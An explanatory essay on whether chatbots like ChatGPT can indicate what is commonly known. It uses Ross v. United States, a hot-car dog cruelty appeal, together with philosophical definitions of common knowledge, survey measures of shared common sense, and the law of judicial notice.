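# Should language models be treated as authorities on what is commonly known?

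## The question and the court case that raised it

Language models are computer systems that learn to predict text, and they answer a question by generating a likely continuation of it. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is built on such models. Hundreds of millions of people use it to look things up, and some now use it to settle whether everybody knows a particular fact. Judges have a practical interest in this because courts let a jury rely on common knowledge that nobody has proved in evidence, and no register of common knowledge exists.

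The practice came before the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the highest local court in Washington, in *Ross v. United States*, a case about a dog in a hot car. Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025) each wrote an opinion, and the court issued its decision on 20 February 2025.

### A conviction that leaned on common knowledge

On 4 September 2023, Niya Ross parked her car in Washington, lowered all four windows by three to five inches and left her dog Cinnamon inside. It was the city's hottest 4 September then on record, and the temperature outside reached 98°F (37°C). A passer-by, Zachary Vasile, heard constant barking, tried the doors and called the city. The dispatcher put out a top-level emergency call, and firefighters forced a window further down and freed Cinnamon, who had been in the car for about 35 to 40 minutes. Ross came back about an hour and twenty minutes after leaving.

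Prosecutors charged Ross with cruelty to animals. To convict, they had to show that she failed to give the dog proper protection from the weather, had no excuse, and was aware of a "plain and strong likelihood" of harm. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car. Aristides Torres, an animal control officer who had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in hot cars, testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" when he arrived but could have died if left longer. There was no jury, so the trial judge was the factfinder, the person who decides what happened. He found Ross guilty, remarking that nobody needs an expert to conclude that a dog left that long in a hot car lacks protection from the weather. When Ross appealed, the government argued that it was "common knowledge" that a dog would suffer in such conditions.

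An appeals court reviewing a conviction of this kind considers the evidence in the light most favourable to the verdict and asks whether any rational factfinder could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not retry the case, so the dispute was about how far a factfinder may rely on what everyone supposedly knows.

Judge Vijay Shanker, joined by Judge John Howard, reversed the conviction. Shanker accepted that factfinders may use common sense to draw inferences from evidence, but held that common sense cannot replace missing evidence. He relied on *Long v. United States*, a 2017 decision about a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The car ran and looked decent, and most people would guess that it was worth more than $1,000. The court nonetheless ruled that a jury could not find this beyond a reasonable doubt without evidence of mileage, maintenance or market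 price, because any of these might have lowered the value. Shanker thought that Cinnamon's case lacked evidence in the same way. The car in her case seemed to be parked in the shade of a tree, its windows were open, and the dog showed no symptoms. He cited a Department of Energy web page stating that the air under trees can be as much as 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop, which would put the car at 73°F. He did not vouch for the figure, but used it to show that a confident hunch can rest on a factual mistake.

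Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He pointed out that common sense must fill some gaps, since no witness had testified that a dog is an animal. He thought the issue in each case was whether the particular fact is obvious enough, and that this one was, because anyone who has opened a parked car in summer has felt the blast of heat. He also read the video differently, as showing a windscreen that faced straight into the sun with very little shade. He considered it common knowledge that densely furred dogs are especially vulnerable to heat, whereas Shanker cited the American Kennel Club for the view that many thick-looking coats insulate a dog and help keep it cool. Neither judge had evidence of what the public believes about dogs' coats.

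### The questions put to ChatGPT

Deahl then decided to "briefly scrutinize" his own claim about common knowledge by testing it on the facts of Ross's case and *Jordan v. United States*, a 1970 case in which the same court threw out a cruelty conviction. The owner had left a full-grown German shepherd outdoors for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C), and the court called it common knowledge that some breeds can stand many hours of extreme cold.

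Deahl asked ChatGPT whether a dog is harmed if its owner leaves it in a car for eighty minutes in 98-degree heat with the windows slightly open. The reply began with "Yes", described the conditions as very harmful and said the inside of such a car would be over 120°F within minutes. He then asked the same about a German shepherd left outdoors for five hours at 25 degrees. The reply amounted to "it depends" and listed the dog's health and age, its coat, its activity, its access to shelter and the duration as factors, though his question had already specified the duration. The first answer seemed to him to show harm beyond a reasonable doubt and the second to leave doubt, and both agreed with his own common sense. By that reasoning, the court had been right to reverse in *Jordan* and should have affirmed in *Ross*.

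Deahl wrote in a footnote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can answer questions that few people could. For example, it correctly named niobium when he asked for the forty-first element of the periodic table. He claimed only that a statement's being true is some reason to think it is common knowledge, and that its being false is a much stronger reason to think it is not. The strength of the first reason depends on how often ChatGPT is right about things people do not know, which Deahl did not try to estimate. He added that each of his three law clerks had also asked ChatGPT the hot-car question, and that every reply opened with an unequivocal "Yes", though the wording varied slightly.

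The majority said in its own footnote that it shared his doubt about the proxy. It then applied his method to *Long*, asking ChatGPT what a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid without significant dents would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT answered $3,000 to $5,000. Even the low end is three times the $1,000 value that the jury in *Long* had not been entitled to assume. Shanker was in effect arguing that *Long* would have been decided the other way if ChatGPT's confidence marked the limit of what a factfinder may infer.

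Deahl saw no conflict, noting that ChatGPT had written only that the price would "likely" fall in that range and had named mileage and condition as things that could take it outside. He asked again, this time whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt. ChatGPT replied that this was likely, but that certainty to that standard depended on condition, mileage, location and the market. When he asked in the same way about the dog, it answered "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt".

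In the reply that the majority printed, however, mileage and condition move the price within the range but never below $3,000, so Deahl saw more caution in it than was there. His second question also changed the task, because the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" makes a model more likely to produce text about legal proof. The *Long* opinion, which lists the same factors as the model's answer, had been public since 2017, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was in the training data.

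Andrew Lim re-ran Deahl's questions two months after the decision in *Chatbot of the Common People* (University of Melbourne, 2025). ChatGPT again answered that the hot car was very harmful to the dog, and it agreed with Deahl's translation into reasonable doubt. Anthropic's Claude called the hot car extremely dangerous but answered that neither the hot-car answer nor the cold-weather one met the criminal standard.

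A more basic problem with Deahl's original question was that it mentioned the open windows but not the tree, so the "Yes" could not help with the point his colleagues doubted. It also asked about harm, and none of the questions that judges on either side reported typing asked what people know or believe. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites the case as one of judges querying models for "what common knowledge holds about the world", which describes the judges' purpose better than their queries.

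ChatGPT's replies had no legal force in *Ross*. A court can accept a fact without evidence when it is not open to reasonable dispute. This is called judicial notice, and Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs it in federal courts. The only judicial notice in *Ross* was the trial judge's, and it covered a National Weather Service printout of the day's temperatures, not anything ChatGPT produced. Deahl used ChatGPT in a dissent, which is not binding, and described that use as a "bit of color commentary".

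Howard wrote separately because, as he noted, the opinions were his court's first published discussion of AI tools in decision-making. He broadly welcomed the technology and argued that judges will have to become competent with it even if they prefer to avoid it. His worries were mostly about bias and confidentiality. For instance, a judge who feeds briefs into a tool that trains on its users' data might reveal who is hearing a case before the court has announced it. Howard thought his colleagues' general questions posed no such danger and did not hand the decision over to a machine. He did not address whether ChatGPT's "Yes" was evidence of what people know.

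Commentators made the split between the judges look wider than it was. Lim wrote that Deahl "certainly thought" a model could show what an ordinary person would know, which is hard to reconcile with the niobium footnote. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) fairly contrasts Shanker's scepticism with Deahl's use of ChatGPT's outputs to support his position, but it omits the doubt the two shared. *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy the month after the decision, described the case as going further than the earlier experiments of Judge Kevin Newsom, who had asked chatbots what words ordinarily mean. The post was "quite skeptical" that such systems were reliable enough to quote in an opinion.

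### How a language model comes to answer

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "For a long time I went to bed", after which a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. A model with only this training doesn't reliably answer questions. As Curl and colleagues illustrate, it might follow "What is landscaping?" with "What is hiking?" In post-training, developers train it further on sample instructions with suitable responses, and on ratings or rewards that favour some responses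 over others, until it behaves like an assistant. Neither stage is designed to record how many people believe something. The finished product, such as ChatGPT, adds a chat window, hidden instructions, filters and often web search. It builds each reply by sampling likely words one at a time, so the same question can produce different wording, as Deahl's clerks found.

### Truth, public belief and the model's word

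The argument in *Ross* conflated three questions that need different evidence: whether a claim is true, whether most people believe it, and whether a model's output is a good reason to conclude either.

ChatGPT was right about the general danger of leaving a dog in a hot car. *Materials Selection, Environmental Ageing, and Circular Design of Canine Vehicle Restraint Systems*, a 2026 engineering review, reports cabin temperatures of 109 to 144°F (43 to 62°C) by 1 p.m. in cars parked on clear days, when the air outside was no hotter than 93°F. *Dogs Don't Die Just in Hot Cars*, a 2020 study of heat illness in British dogs, states that any dog confined in a hot car will overheat, with time and temperature determining how badly. The measurements also give Shanker's doubt some support. *How to transport veterinary drugs in insulated boxes to avoid thermal damage* (2017) names partly opened windows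 as the most effective way to lower the temperature inside a parked car. In the review's figures, seat surfaces averaged 106°F after about an hour in shade, which is still hot, compared with 124°F without it. The majority was concerned with the temperature in Ross's own car, and nobody has a reading of it.

What most people believe about dogs in hot cars is a separate question that veterinary data cannot settle. Answering it requires finding out what people in a specified population think, such as jurors in Washington, dog owners or adults in general. A claim is widely believed when most of that population accepts it, whether or not it is true. It is commonly known when it is true and most of them know it. The court had no survey. A passer-by, a dispatcher and a fire crew all acted as though the dog was in danger, which is suggestive, but they are a handful of people, and some of them respond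 to emergencies for a living. According to the British study, welfare charities and veterinary organisations run a "Dogs die in hot cars" campaign every year, which could be a sign that the message has reached nearly everyone or that the charities think it has not.

ChatGPT's standing as a source depends on its record, which may differ between facts about the world and what people commonly know. Its answer about niobium was correct, but Deahl couldn't tell from it whether the person next to him on the bus could have given the same answer. Or suppose most people think, as Deahl does, that a dense coat makes a dog suffer more in the heat, but the American Kennel Club is right that for many dogs it does the opposite. A model that gave the Club's answer would be a good source on dogs, but a judge who took that answer as a report of what everybody knows would be wrong about the public.

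## What it means for something to be commonly known

The opinions in *Ross* moved back and forth between "common sense" and "common knowledge". *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* quotes the historian Sophia Rosenfeld, who points out that "common sense" can mean either a basic human ability to judge everyday matters or the truisms that sensible people accept without argument. Shanker had the ability in mind when he wrote about inferences from evidence, whereas the government was relying on a truism about dogs in hot cars. Whether people share a truism is a factual question about those people, and a judge who reasons well can still get it wrong.

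### Belief, knowledge and expert agreement

A commonly known claim has to be true, because nobody can know something untrue. Formal theories of knowledge include the axiom that if a person knows that A, then A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) notes that without this axiom, the theory describes belief instead. Knowing also takes more than being right. Most philosophers would deny that someone who correctly guesses that the forty-first element is niobium knows it. Surveys usually ask people whether they agree with a statement, which measures belief. Showing that the statement is commonly known also requires checking that it is true and that people are not guessing.

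Experts can agree on something that the public rejects or has never heard of. For much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many scientists trusted common sense as a guide to how nature works, but quantum mechanics ended that trust in the early twentieth. One can infer very little about what an ordinary person believes from what physicists now agree on. Expert agreement is usually good evidence that a claim is true, but it is evidence that the claim is commonly known only if there is reason to think the experts' view has reached everyone else, for instance because schools teach it.

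### Common knowledge in the strict sense

Philosophers and economists use "common knowledge" in a much stricter sense. For them, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The Stanford entry illustrates the gap with a class whose instructor is running late. Every student has heard that he will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has, so nobody knows that everyone knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he would be late. Her classmates learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and that the others know this too.

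This can change what people do. In another of the entry's examples, friends have finished a meal of barbecued ribs, and exactly two of them, Cathy and Mark, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but Cathy and Mark can see each other's, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped it off. At the first ring nobody moves, because Cathy thinks Mark may be the only messy one, and Mark thinks the same about her. At the second ring Cathy reasons that if her own face were clean, Mark would have seen no sauce on anyone else and would have wiped his face at the first ring. He did not, so she must be messy. Mark reasons in the same way, and both wipe their faces. They needed the announcement even though both already knew that somebody was messy.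 Before it, Cathy could not be sure that Mark knew this, since her own face might have been clean.

David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, which explains how people coordinate on such things as the meanings of words. A finite mind does not seem able to hold an endless series of beliefs about what others know, so Lewis replaced actual belief with reason to believe, which a person can have without ever forming the thought. He then gave a short list of conditions that generate the whole series. Everyone must have reason to believe that some public state of affairs holds, such as an announcement having been made. That state of affairs must give each person reason to believe that the others also have reason to believe it holds, and it must indicate the fact in question. People must also know that they share standards of reasoning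 and background information, so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusion. These conditions can be met even when the conclusion is false, since a whole room can hear a false announcement. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate" for that reason.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge between two people mathematically. An event becomes common knowledge between them if, for example, both are present when it happens and see each other there. The paper includes an example with four equally likely states of the world, which is easier to follow as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules, and the card is the 1.

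Ann has learned that the card is low, and Ben has learned that it is not the 4, so both know that it is not the 4. Ann also knows that Ben knows this, because he would have learned the same thing from either low card. Ben, however, cannot rule out the 3. If the card were the 3, Ann would have learned only that it was high, and she could not have ruled out the 4. So Ben does not know that Ann knows, and common knowledge fails at the second level, which requires each player to know that the other knows.

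Aumann used the case to show the limits of a theorem. If two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, the updated probabilities must be equal. Ann gives a probability of 1/2 to the event that the card is the 1 or the 4, and Ben gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the theorem doesn't require the two to be equal, because they are known to both without being common knowledge.

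Very little of what people say "everybody knows" meets this standard, and a court does not need it to. A juror can rely on knowing that parked cars heat up without considering what the other jurors think she thinks. The second link, knowing what others know, matters more in practice because people decide what to explain by guessing what others already know.

### Four hard cases

A popular misconception is widely believed without being commonly known. *Common sense*, a review of folk wisdom for researchers who study local knowledge of nature and medicine, reports that members of the Ao-Naga people in north-east India told one of its authors that insects can see at night "because they cannot close their eyes". Insects do lack eyelids, but this does not explain their night vision. The review relies here on conversations rather than a survey, so it does not establish how many Ao-Naga people accept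 the explanation. If most do, it is a popular misconception that presumably feels as obvious to them as a true explanation would, so how obvious a claim feels is a poor guide to whether it is common knowledge.

A fact can be true without being commonly known. Few people besides chemists know niobium's place in the periodic table, for example. Anyone with a phone can find it in seconds, but being able to look something up is different from knowing it.

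Some facts are common knowledge only within one town or trade. Suppose a ferry's regular passengers all know that the last boat leaves early in winter, but hardly anyone else does. "Everybody knows the last boat leaves early" is then true of the passengers but not of the whole country. Similarly, a jury might not know what every animal control officer knows about dogs in hot cars.

The hardest case is a fact too obvious for anyone to state. "A grain of sand is very small" is one of the statements in the survey data discussed below. Most people have probably never said it, and many may never have consciously thought it. They would still agree at once if asked, and it would be odd to say they only learned it then. Lewis's move from actual belief to reason to believe helps here. A sensible definition counts what people would immediately accept given what they already know, but not everything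 they could work out with effort, since that would make every theorem of school geometry common knowledge. The boundary is unclear, and a survey can make it less clear by prompting people to form opinions they did not have before.

### Naming the population and the threshold

The ferry example shows that "commonly known" is an incomplete description unless it specifies a population and a place. It usually needs a date as well, because people learn and forget.

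A country can be too large a unit for describing what is commonly known. *Common to Whom?* (2026) gathered answers to 515 questions about everyday customs in five regions of India. Of the 132 questions with a valid answer from every region, only 52 (39%) got the same answer in all five. The regions agreed most often on traffic and transport, where national rules apply, and least often on festivals and rituals. People often disagreed within a region too. West India reached a consensus on 69% of the questions, and East India on 54%. Most questions about what "everyone in India" does at a wedding have no answer that holds across the country.

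The word "most" also needs a number. In the survey data, 12 of the 21 people (57%) who rated the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. That is a majority, but nobody would say on that basis that everyone accepts it. The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. A comedian deciding whether a joke needs explaining might settle for 70% of the audience, while a court that lets common knowledge stand in for evidence in a criminal trial has reason to want much more. A complete version of the government's claim in *Ross* would be clumsy, but a survey could show it to be wrong. It would be something like "at least 95% of adults living in Washington in 2023 knew that a dog in a car under these conditions was in danger".

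### A score for common sense

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, devised a way to measure how far a population shares a belief. They showed people one statement at a time and asked whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, reused the answers to test language models and set out the formulas in full.

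Let p be the share of people who agree with a statement. The first ingredient of the score is consensus:

consensus = 2 × |p − 0.5|

It is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. The second ingredient, awareness, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view, whatever their own view is. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

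commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Twenty-two people rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen of them agreed, so p is 19/22, or about 0.864, and consensus is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 73%. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most people to agree, which was correct, so awareness is 21/22, or 95%. The statement's score is the square root of 0.73 × 0.95, or 83%.

Multiplying consensus and awareness means that a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other. In the class with the late instructor, suppose every student believes that he will be late but thinks that the others do not. Consensus is 100% and awareness is zero, so the score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. A thin majority also limits the score. For the aphorism about showing up, consensus is only 14%, so the score could not have passed 38% even if every rater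 had predicted the majority correctly.

Awareness corresponds roughly to the second link in Lewis's and Aumann's chain. The measure stops there, which seems reasonable because few people have stable views about what others think that others think. Commonsensicality differs from being commonly known in two ways. First, a fact that everyone knows privately is commonly known but can score zero. Second, the score doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. Nguyen and colleagues present this as an advantage because researchers don't have to decide which answers are correct, but it also means that a universal error would score 100% if everyone expected everyone else to share it. A statement that everybody rejects scores just as high as one that everybody accepts, because consensus measures the distance from an even split in either direction. A high score is good evidence that people share a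 view and realise that they share it, but someone still has to check whether the view is right.

### How much people differ

Whiting and Watts recruited their raters in September 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The final sample was 2,046 people. Each rated 50 statements drawn at random from a collection of 4,407, so each statement had about 23 raters. Nguyen and colleagues report that nearly all of the raters lived in the United States. Their average age was 44, about 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. The survey did not specify who "most other people" were, so each rater predicted the views of whatever population came to mind.

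The statements came from seven sources. Some were plain, such as "A ball is round", from a database built to teach computers everyday facts. Others came from news reports, books of aphorisms and American campaign emails, the source of "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats". Researchers had also asked online participants to write some. All of them were candidates for common sense because somebody had put them forward as obvious or at least persuasive.

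Scores varied widely. The median statement scored 70%. Since awareness cannot exceed 100%, that score requires consensus of at least 49%, so for half of the statements at least 75% of raters, not 70%, gave the same answer. The median person scored 79% on a matching measure for individuals, which means that a typical rater sided with the majority, and predicted it correctly, about four times in five.

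Statements that raters classed as facts scored on average 9.4 points higher than those they classed as opinions, and people also agreed more about the physical world than about social life. Liu's (2024) summary of the study for a reading group at the University of Hong Kong, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, lists technology, natural science and geography among the higher-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the lower ones. Statements people gave when asked directly for common sense also scored higher than those taken from writing meant to persuade. This is a reason to doubt that everybody knows a claim just because someone arguing for it says "as everybody knows."

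The differences between people were smaller and harder to explain. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a person's age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on the score. More socially perceptive people did tend to score higher; the researchers measured perceptiveness by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes. These results do not show that every group shares the same common sense. The study compared how well different Americans matched a single overall majority. It had hardly any raters outside the United States, so it could not detect differences like those found between Indian regions.

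Whiting and Watts also asked how many beliefs a large group holds in common. They called this "pq common sense", where p is now a share of the people and q a share of the statements, and looked for groups in which everyone gave the same response to every statement in a set. No participant could rate all 4,407 statements, so they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict the roughly nine million that were missing. They analysed 50 statements chosen to range from low to high scores. By Liu's account, only about 8% of people shared the same responses to a quarter of these statements, and almost nobody shared the same responses to half. Whiting and Watts thought even these figures were probably too high, partly because their model tended to overestimate agreement. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article from Watts's laboratory, concludes that "common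 sense is not so common", and Whiting told an interviewer that each person's version of it "may be uniquely their own".

### What is left for a model to track

The data do not go so far as to show that everyone's common sense is unique. If it were, there would be no common knowledge for a model to be right or wrong about.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking people to match on many statements at once. Suppose 90% of people accept each of thirteen statements, about a quarter of a set of 50, and that accepting one has no bearing on accepting another. The share who accept all thirteen is 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25%. For twenty-five statements, it is 7%. A population can therefore agree strongly about each fact while hardly any two people hold the same full set of beliefs. Figures for whole sets help show how alike people's minds are, but a judge usually needs to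 know about one fact at a time.

The statements were also a severe test, because raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 as opinions, and a campaign slogan or an aphorism is a poor example of what people mean by common knowledge. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people estimated others' beliefs almost perfectly, on average, for statements on technical topics. Shared common sense probably consists mostly of the kind of plain facts that judges tend to want.

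Some of the spread is sampling noise. With 22 raters, 19 of whom agree, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider population that would agree runs from about 67% to 95%. A statement that divided the public evenly would still show consensus of around 17% on average in a sample of 23, because small samples rarely split evenly. Nguyen and colleagues randomly divided the raters into two halves, scored every statement in each half and found a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. They took this to show how much human judgments vary, but each half had only about a dozen raters per statement. A standard correction for halving a sample (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the full set. That is high enough to show broad patterns across thousands of statements, but not to tell from the scores whether any particular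 statement is common knowledge.

So once the wording, population and date are fixed, a model can estimate what share of people would accept a statement and what share would expect most others to accept it, even if the statement is divisive. A model that put agreement with the aphorism about showing up at 57% would be a better guide to those raters than one that answered that everybody believes it, or that nobody does. Whether "everybody knows" something remains indefinite without a specified population and threshold, so a model's answer to that question relies on unstated choices of both. In *Ross*, the judges could have asked what share of Washington's adults thought that a dog in Cinnamon's position was in danger. Interviews with 400 randomly chosen adult residents would have given the figure to within about five percentage points.

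## How courts decide what needs no proof

No trial could finish if the parties had to prove everything. In 1302 an English court dismissed a claim against a man sued as John de Wilton, without hearing evidence about his name, because the judges said all England knew him as Willington. Judicial notice is the modern form of this practice. Bellin and Ferguson (2014), in *Trial by Google*, trace its history and quote the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who said its purpose was to save time, labour and expense on matters that nobody genuinely contests. Judicial notice also guards against absurd results, since a judge limited to the parties' evidence might have to make a finding that everyone in the room knew was wrong.

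When a court takes judicial notice of a fact, a party who thinks the fact is false loses most of the usual means of showing it. For example, the party can't cross-examine an almanac as it could a witness. The rules therefore allow judicial notice only in clear cases.

### What Rule 201 requires

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and Rule 201 is the only one about judicial notice. A federal court may notice a fact that is "not subject to reasonable dispute" because it is either "generally known within the trial court's territorial jurisdiction" or can be accurately and readily determined from "sources whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Wigmore's example of a notorious fact, that 4 July is the anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, is of the first kind. The day of the week on which Niya Ross parked her car is of the second, since hardly anyone remembers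 it but anyone can look it up in a calendar.

Only the first route concerns what is commonly known. In the older practice, as Bellin and Ferguson describe it, the judge represented the community's general knowledge, and a map merely confirmed what the judge already knew. The second route lets a judge who has never heard of a fact rely on the authority of the source.

A judge may take notice of a fact without being asked, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. Either can happen at any stage, including on appeal. A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the court should notice the fact and how to state it, even if the judge has already noticed it. The Advisory Committee that drafted the *Rules of Evidence* explained in the notes printed with them that a party may get no warning, because judges often do not realise they are taking notice.

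In a civil case, the judge tells the jury to accept a judicially noticed fact as conclusive, and the other side cannot offer the jury evidence against it. In a criminal case, the judge tells the jury that it "may or may not" accept the fact as conclusive. The Advisory Committee had wanted the civil rule for both, reasoning that the right to a jury does not extend to matters beyond reasonable dispute. The House Judiciary Committee thought that requiring a criminal jury to accept any fact was contrary to the spirit of the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial, so it returned to an earlier draft that let the jury decide.

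### The facts that Rule 201 does not govern

Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, which are the facts of the particular case, such as who did what, where, when, how and why. Legislative facts are those a court relies on when it decides what the law should be. In *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court kept an old rule against one spouse testifying against the other, partly because it thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage, which is a disputable claim. The Committee left legislative facts out of the rule because judges could hardly develop the law if they could consider only undisputed facts. Judges may look for these facts anywhere, so Rule 201 would not stop a judge from asking a chatbot whether testifying ruins marriages, although the answer would be much easier to challenge than a date.

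The rule also leaves out the background knowledge that people use to understand evidence. When a witness to an accident says "car", the judge and jury assume an automobile with an engine and four wheels, not a railway carriage. The law professor Kenneth Davis, whose work the Committee followed closely, thought every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts. Nobody proves them, the parties have no right to be heard on each one, and the Committee thought formal notice would be the wrong way to handle them. Judge Deahl was referring to this kind of knowledge in *Ross* when he remarked that no witness had testified that a dog is an animal.

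In *United States v. Amado-Núñez* (2004), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the evidence showed that a passenger had flown in from outside Puerto Rico. Evidence of a customs check showed this only if passengers on domestic flights do not go through one. The court said that anyone with "even a modicum of air travel" knows that they do not, as do many people who have only met relatives at an airport or watched films. It added that one could also work this out from statutes and customs regulations, but called that "quite a different matter".

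The boundary between background knowledge and evidence is not always clear. In 1964 the Supreme Court of North Carolina used a table of stopping distances when it reasoned that a driver could not have braked in time to avoid a child. The following year it disapproved of a trial judge who had admitted the same table in evidence by judicial notice. It described its own earlier use as "rhetorical and illustrative", much as Deahl described his use of ChatGPT as colour commentary. The distinction has a point, since a jury may give a table in evidence more weight than an aside in an opinion deserves. But in the earlier case the court seems to have relied on the table to explain why the driver could not have stopped.

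The Committee also doubted that judges told juries to accept general propositions from encyclopedias, or that they should. For example, a court may rely on general knowledge about radar when it decides to admit a speed reading, but the Committee's doubt would apply to telling the jury how radar works and how accurate it is. "A dog left in a hot car is in danger" is also a general proposition, and the Committee would probably have expected it to enter a trial through the factfinder's experience or an expert witness.

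*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a proposed amendment to Rule 104 that would expressly allow judges to consider "common knowledge and experience" when deciding whether evidence is relevant. The Committee unanimously recommended publishing it for comment.

### Whose knowledge counts

In Rule 201, "generally known" means known among people in the court's territory, but the rule doesn't say what percentage of them must know the fact. In *Varcoe v. Lee* (1919), a California court took judicial notice that a stretch of Mission Street in San Francisco was a business district, which it thought probably everyone in the courtroom knew. The evidence scholar Edmund Morgan pointed out that a court in an eastern state could not have said the same. Common knowledge also changes over time. A Texas court held in 1897 that judges must take notice of Sam Houston's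 role as a leader in the war between Texas and Mexico, but Bellin and Ferguson think his role is no longer common knowledge.

Courts have sometimes accepted what is commonly known in a trade rather than in a place. In *United States v. Rappy* (1946), a federal appeals court took judicial notice of the maritime practice of making up a ship's manifest from its bills of lading, the documents that record each shipment. Few people outside shipping would have known that. Rule 201, which came later, refers to a territory and not an occupation, so trade knowledge now fits better under the second route, if a good enough source exists.

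Under Wigmore's rule, judges must disregard information that is private to their own experience and not shared by the parties and the public. This is hard to police, because private knowledge can feel like common knowledge to the person who has it. In 2010 a federal judge in New Mexico took judicial notice that a road was well travelled, relying on the court's "personal experience" and a search on Google Maps. Many local people presumably knew the road was busy, but the fact that the judge had driven on it did not show that they knew.

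In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bello* (1999), a fact qualified for judicial notice by the second route but not the first. Prosecutors had to prove that an assault at a detention centre in Guaynabo, Puerto Rico, took place within the territorial jurisdiction of the United States. The trial judge took judicial notice that it did, although this was an element of the crime. On appeal, the court interpreted "generally known" to cover what people remember rather than what they would have to look up. It thought a reasonable person was unlikely to know of the detention centre, let alone its legal status, so the fact did not qualify as generally known. The court still upheld the ruling by the second route, because the government had supplied official maps and letters.

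By that test, niobium's atomic number is not generally known, though a court could still notice it from a periodic table.

Even a correct generalisation may not settle a particular case. One court took judicial notice that a particular streetcar had a gong because streetcars generally had them. A commentator in the *Harvard Law Review* objected in 1946 that the general fact did not show that any particular streetcar had a gong at a given time. Shanker made much the same objection in *Ross* to judging one car by hot cars in general.

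Judges have also taken judicial notice of things that were false. In 1855 the Supreme Court of Indiana declared, as a matter of general knowledge, that beer was not necessarily any more harmful than lemonade or ice cream. In 1928 a New York court took judicial notice that X-rays carried little or no danger in the hands of specialists. The claim about X-rays may well have been widely believed. When a court mistakes a widely held belief for common knowledge, it makes the error harder to correct, because judicial notice removes the occasion for presenting contrary evidence.

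### How courts treated online maps and Wikipedia

When reference works moved online, courts had to decide which websites were as reliable as printed sources. They accepted Google Maps with little argument. By 2014, judges had used it to take judicial notice of facts, meaning to accept them without proof, including distances, driving times, the layout of neighbourhoods and, in one case, which floors of a building were shops. A federal court in Colorado stated in 2010 that the accuracy of such mapping services "cannot reasonably be questioned". Refusing to take notice of online information could also be a mistake. In 2007 an appeals court reversed a damages ruling because the trial judge had declined to notice a retirement fund's past earnings, which the defendant, Northrop Grumman, had posted on its website.

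Judges often cited Wikipedia, but they generally refused to take judicial notice of facts from it. The law professor Lee Peoples reviewed hundreds of decisions that mentioned Wikipedia and found two in which the court had taken notice based on an entry. One concerned the stadiums in a Philadelphia sports complex. In the other, the court accepted that urea "is an acid having a very low pH", which is wrong, because urea dissolved in water is close to neutral.

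In 2011 a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on Wikipedia for something closer to common knowledge. In a trademark case, it took notice that the Terrible Towel, which Pittsburgh Steelers fans wave at American football games, was famous. The Wikipedia entry called it "the most famous sports rally towel in use". Fame is a fact about what the public knows, and lawyers can prove it with a survey. The entry showed only that somebody had written that the towel was famous. The court was very probably right, but the entry added little, because a judge in the Steelers' home state must already have known that the towel was famous.

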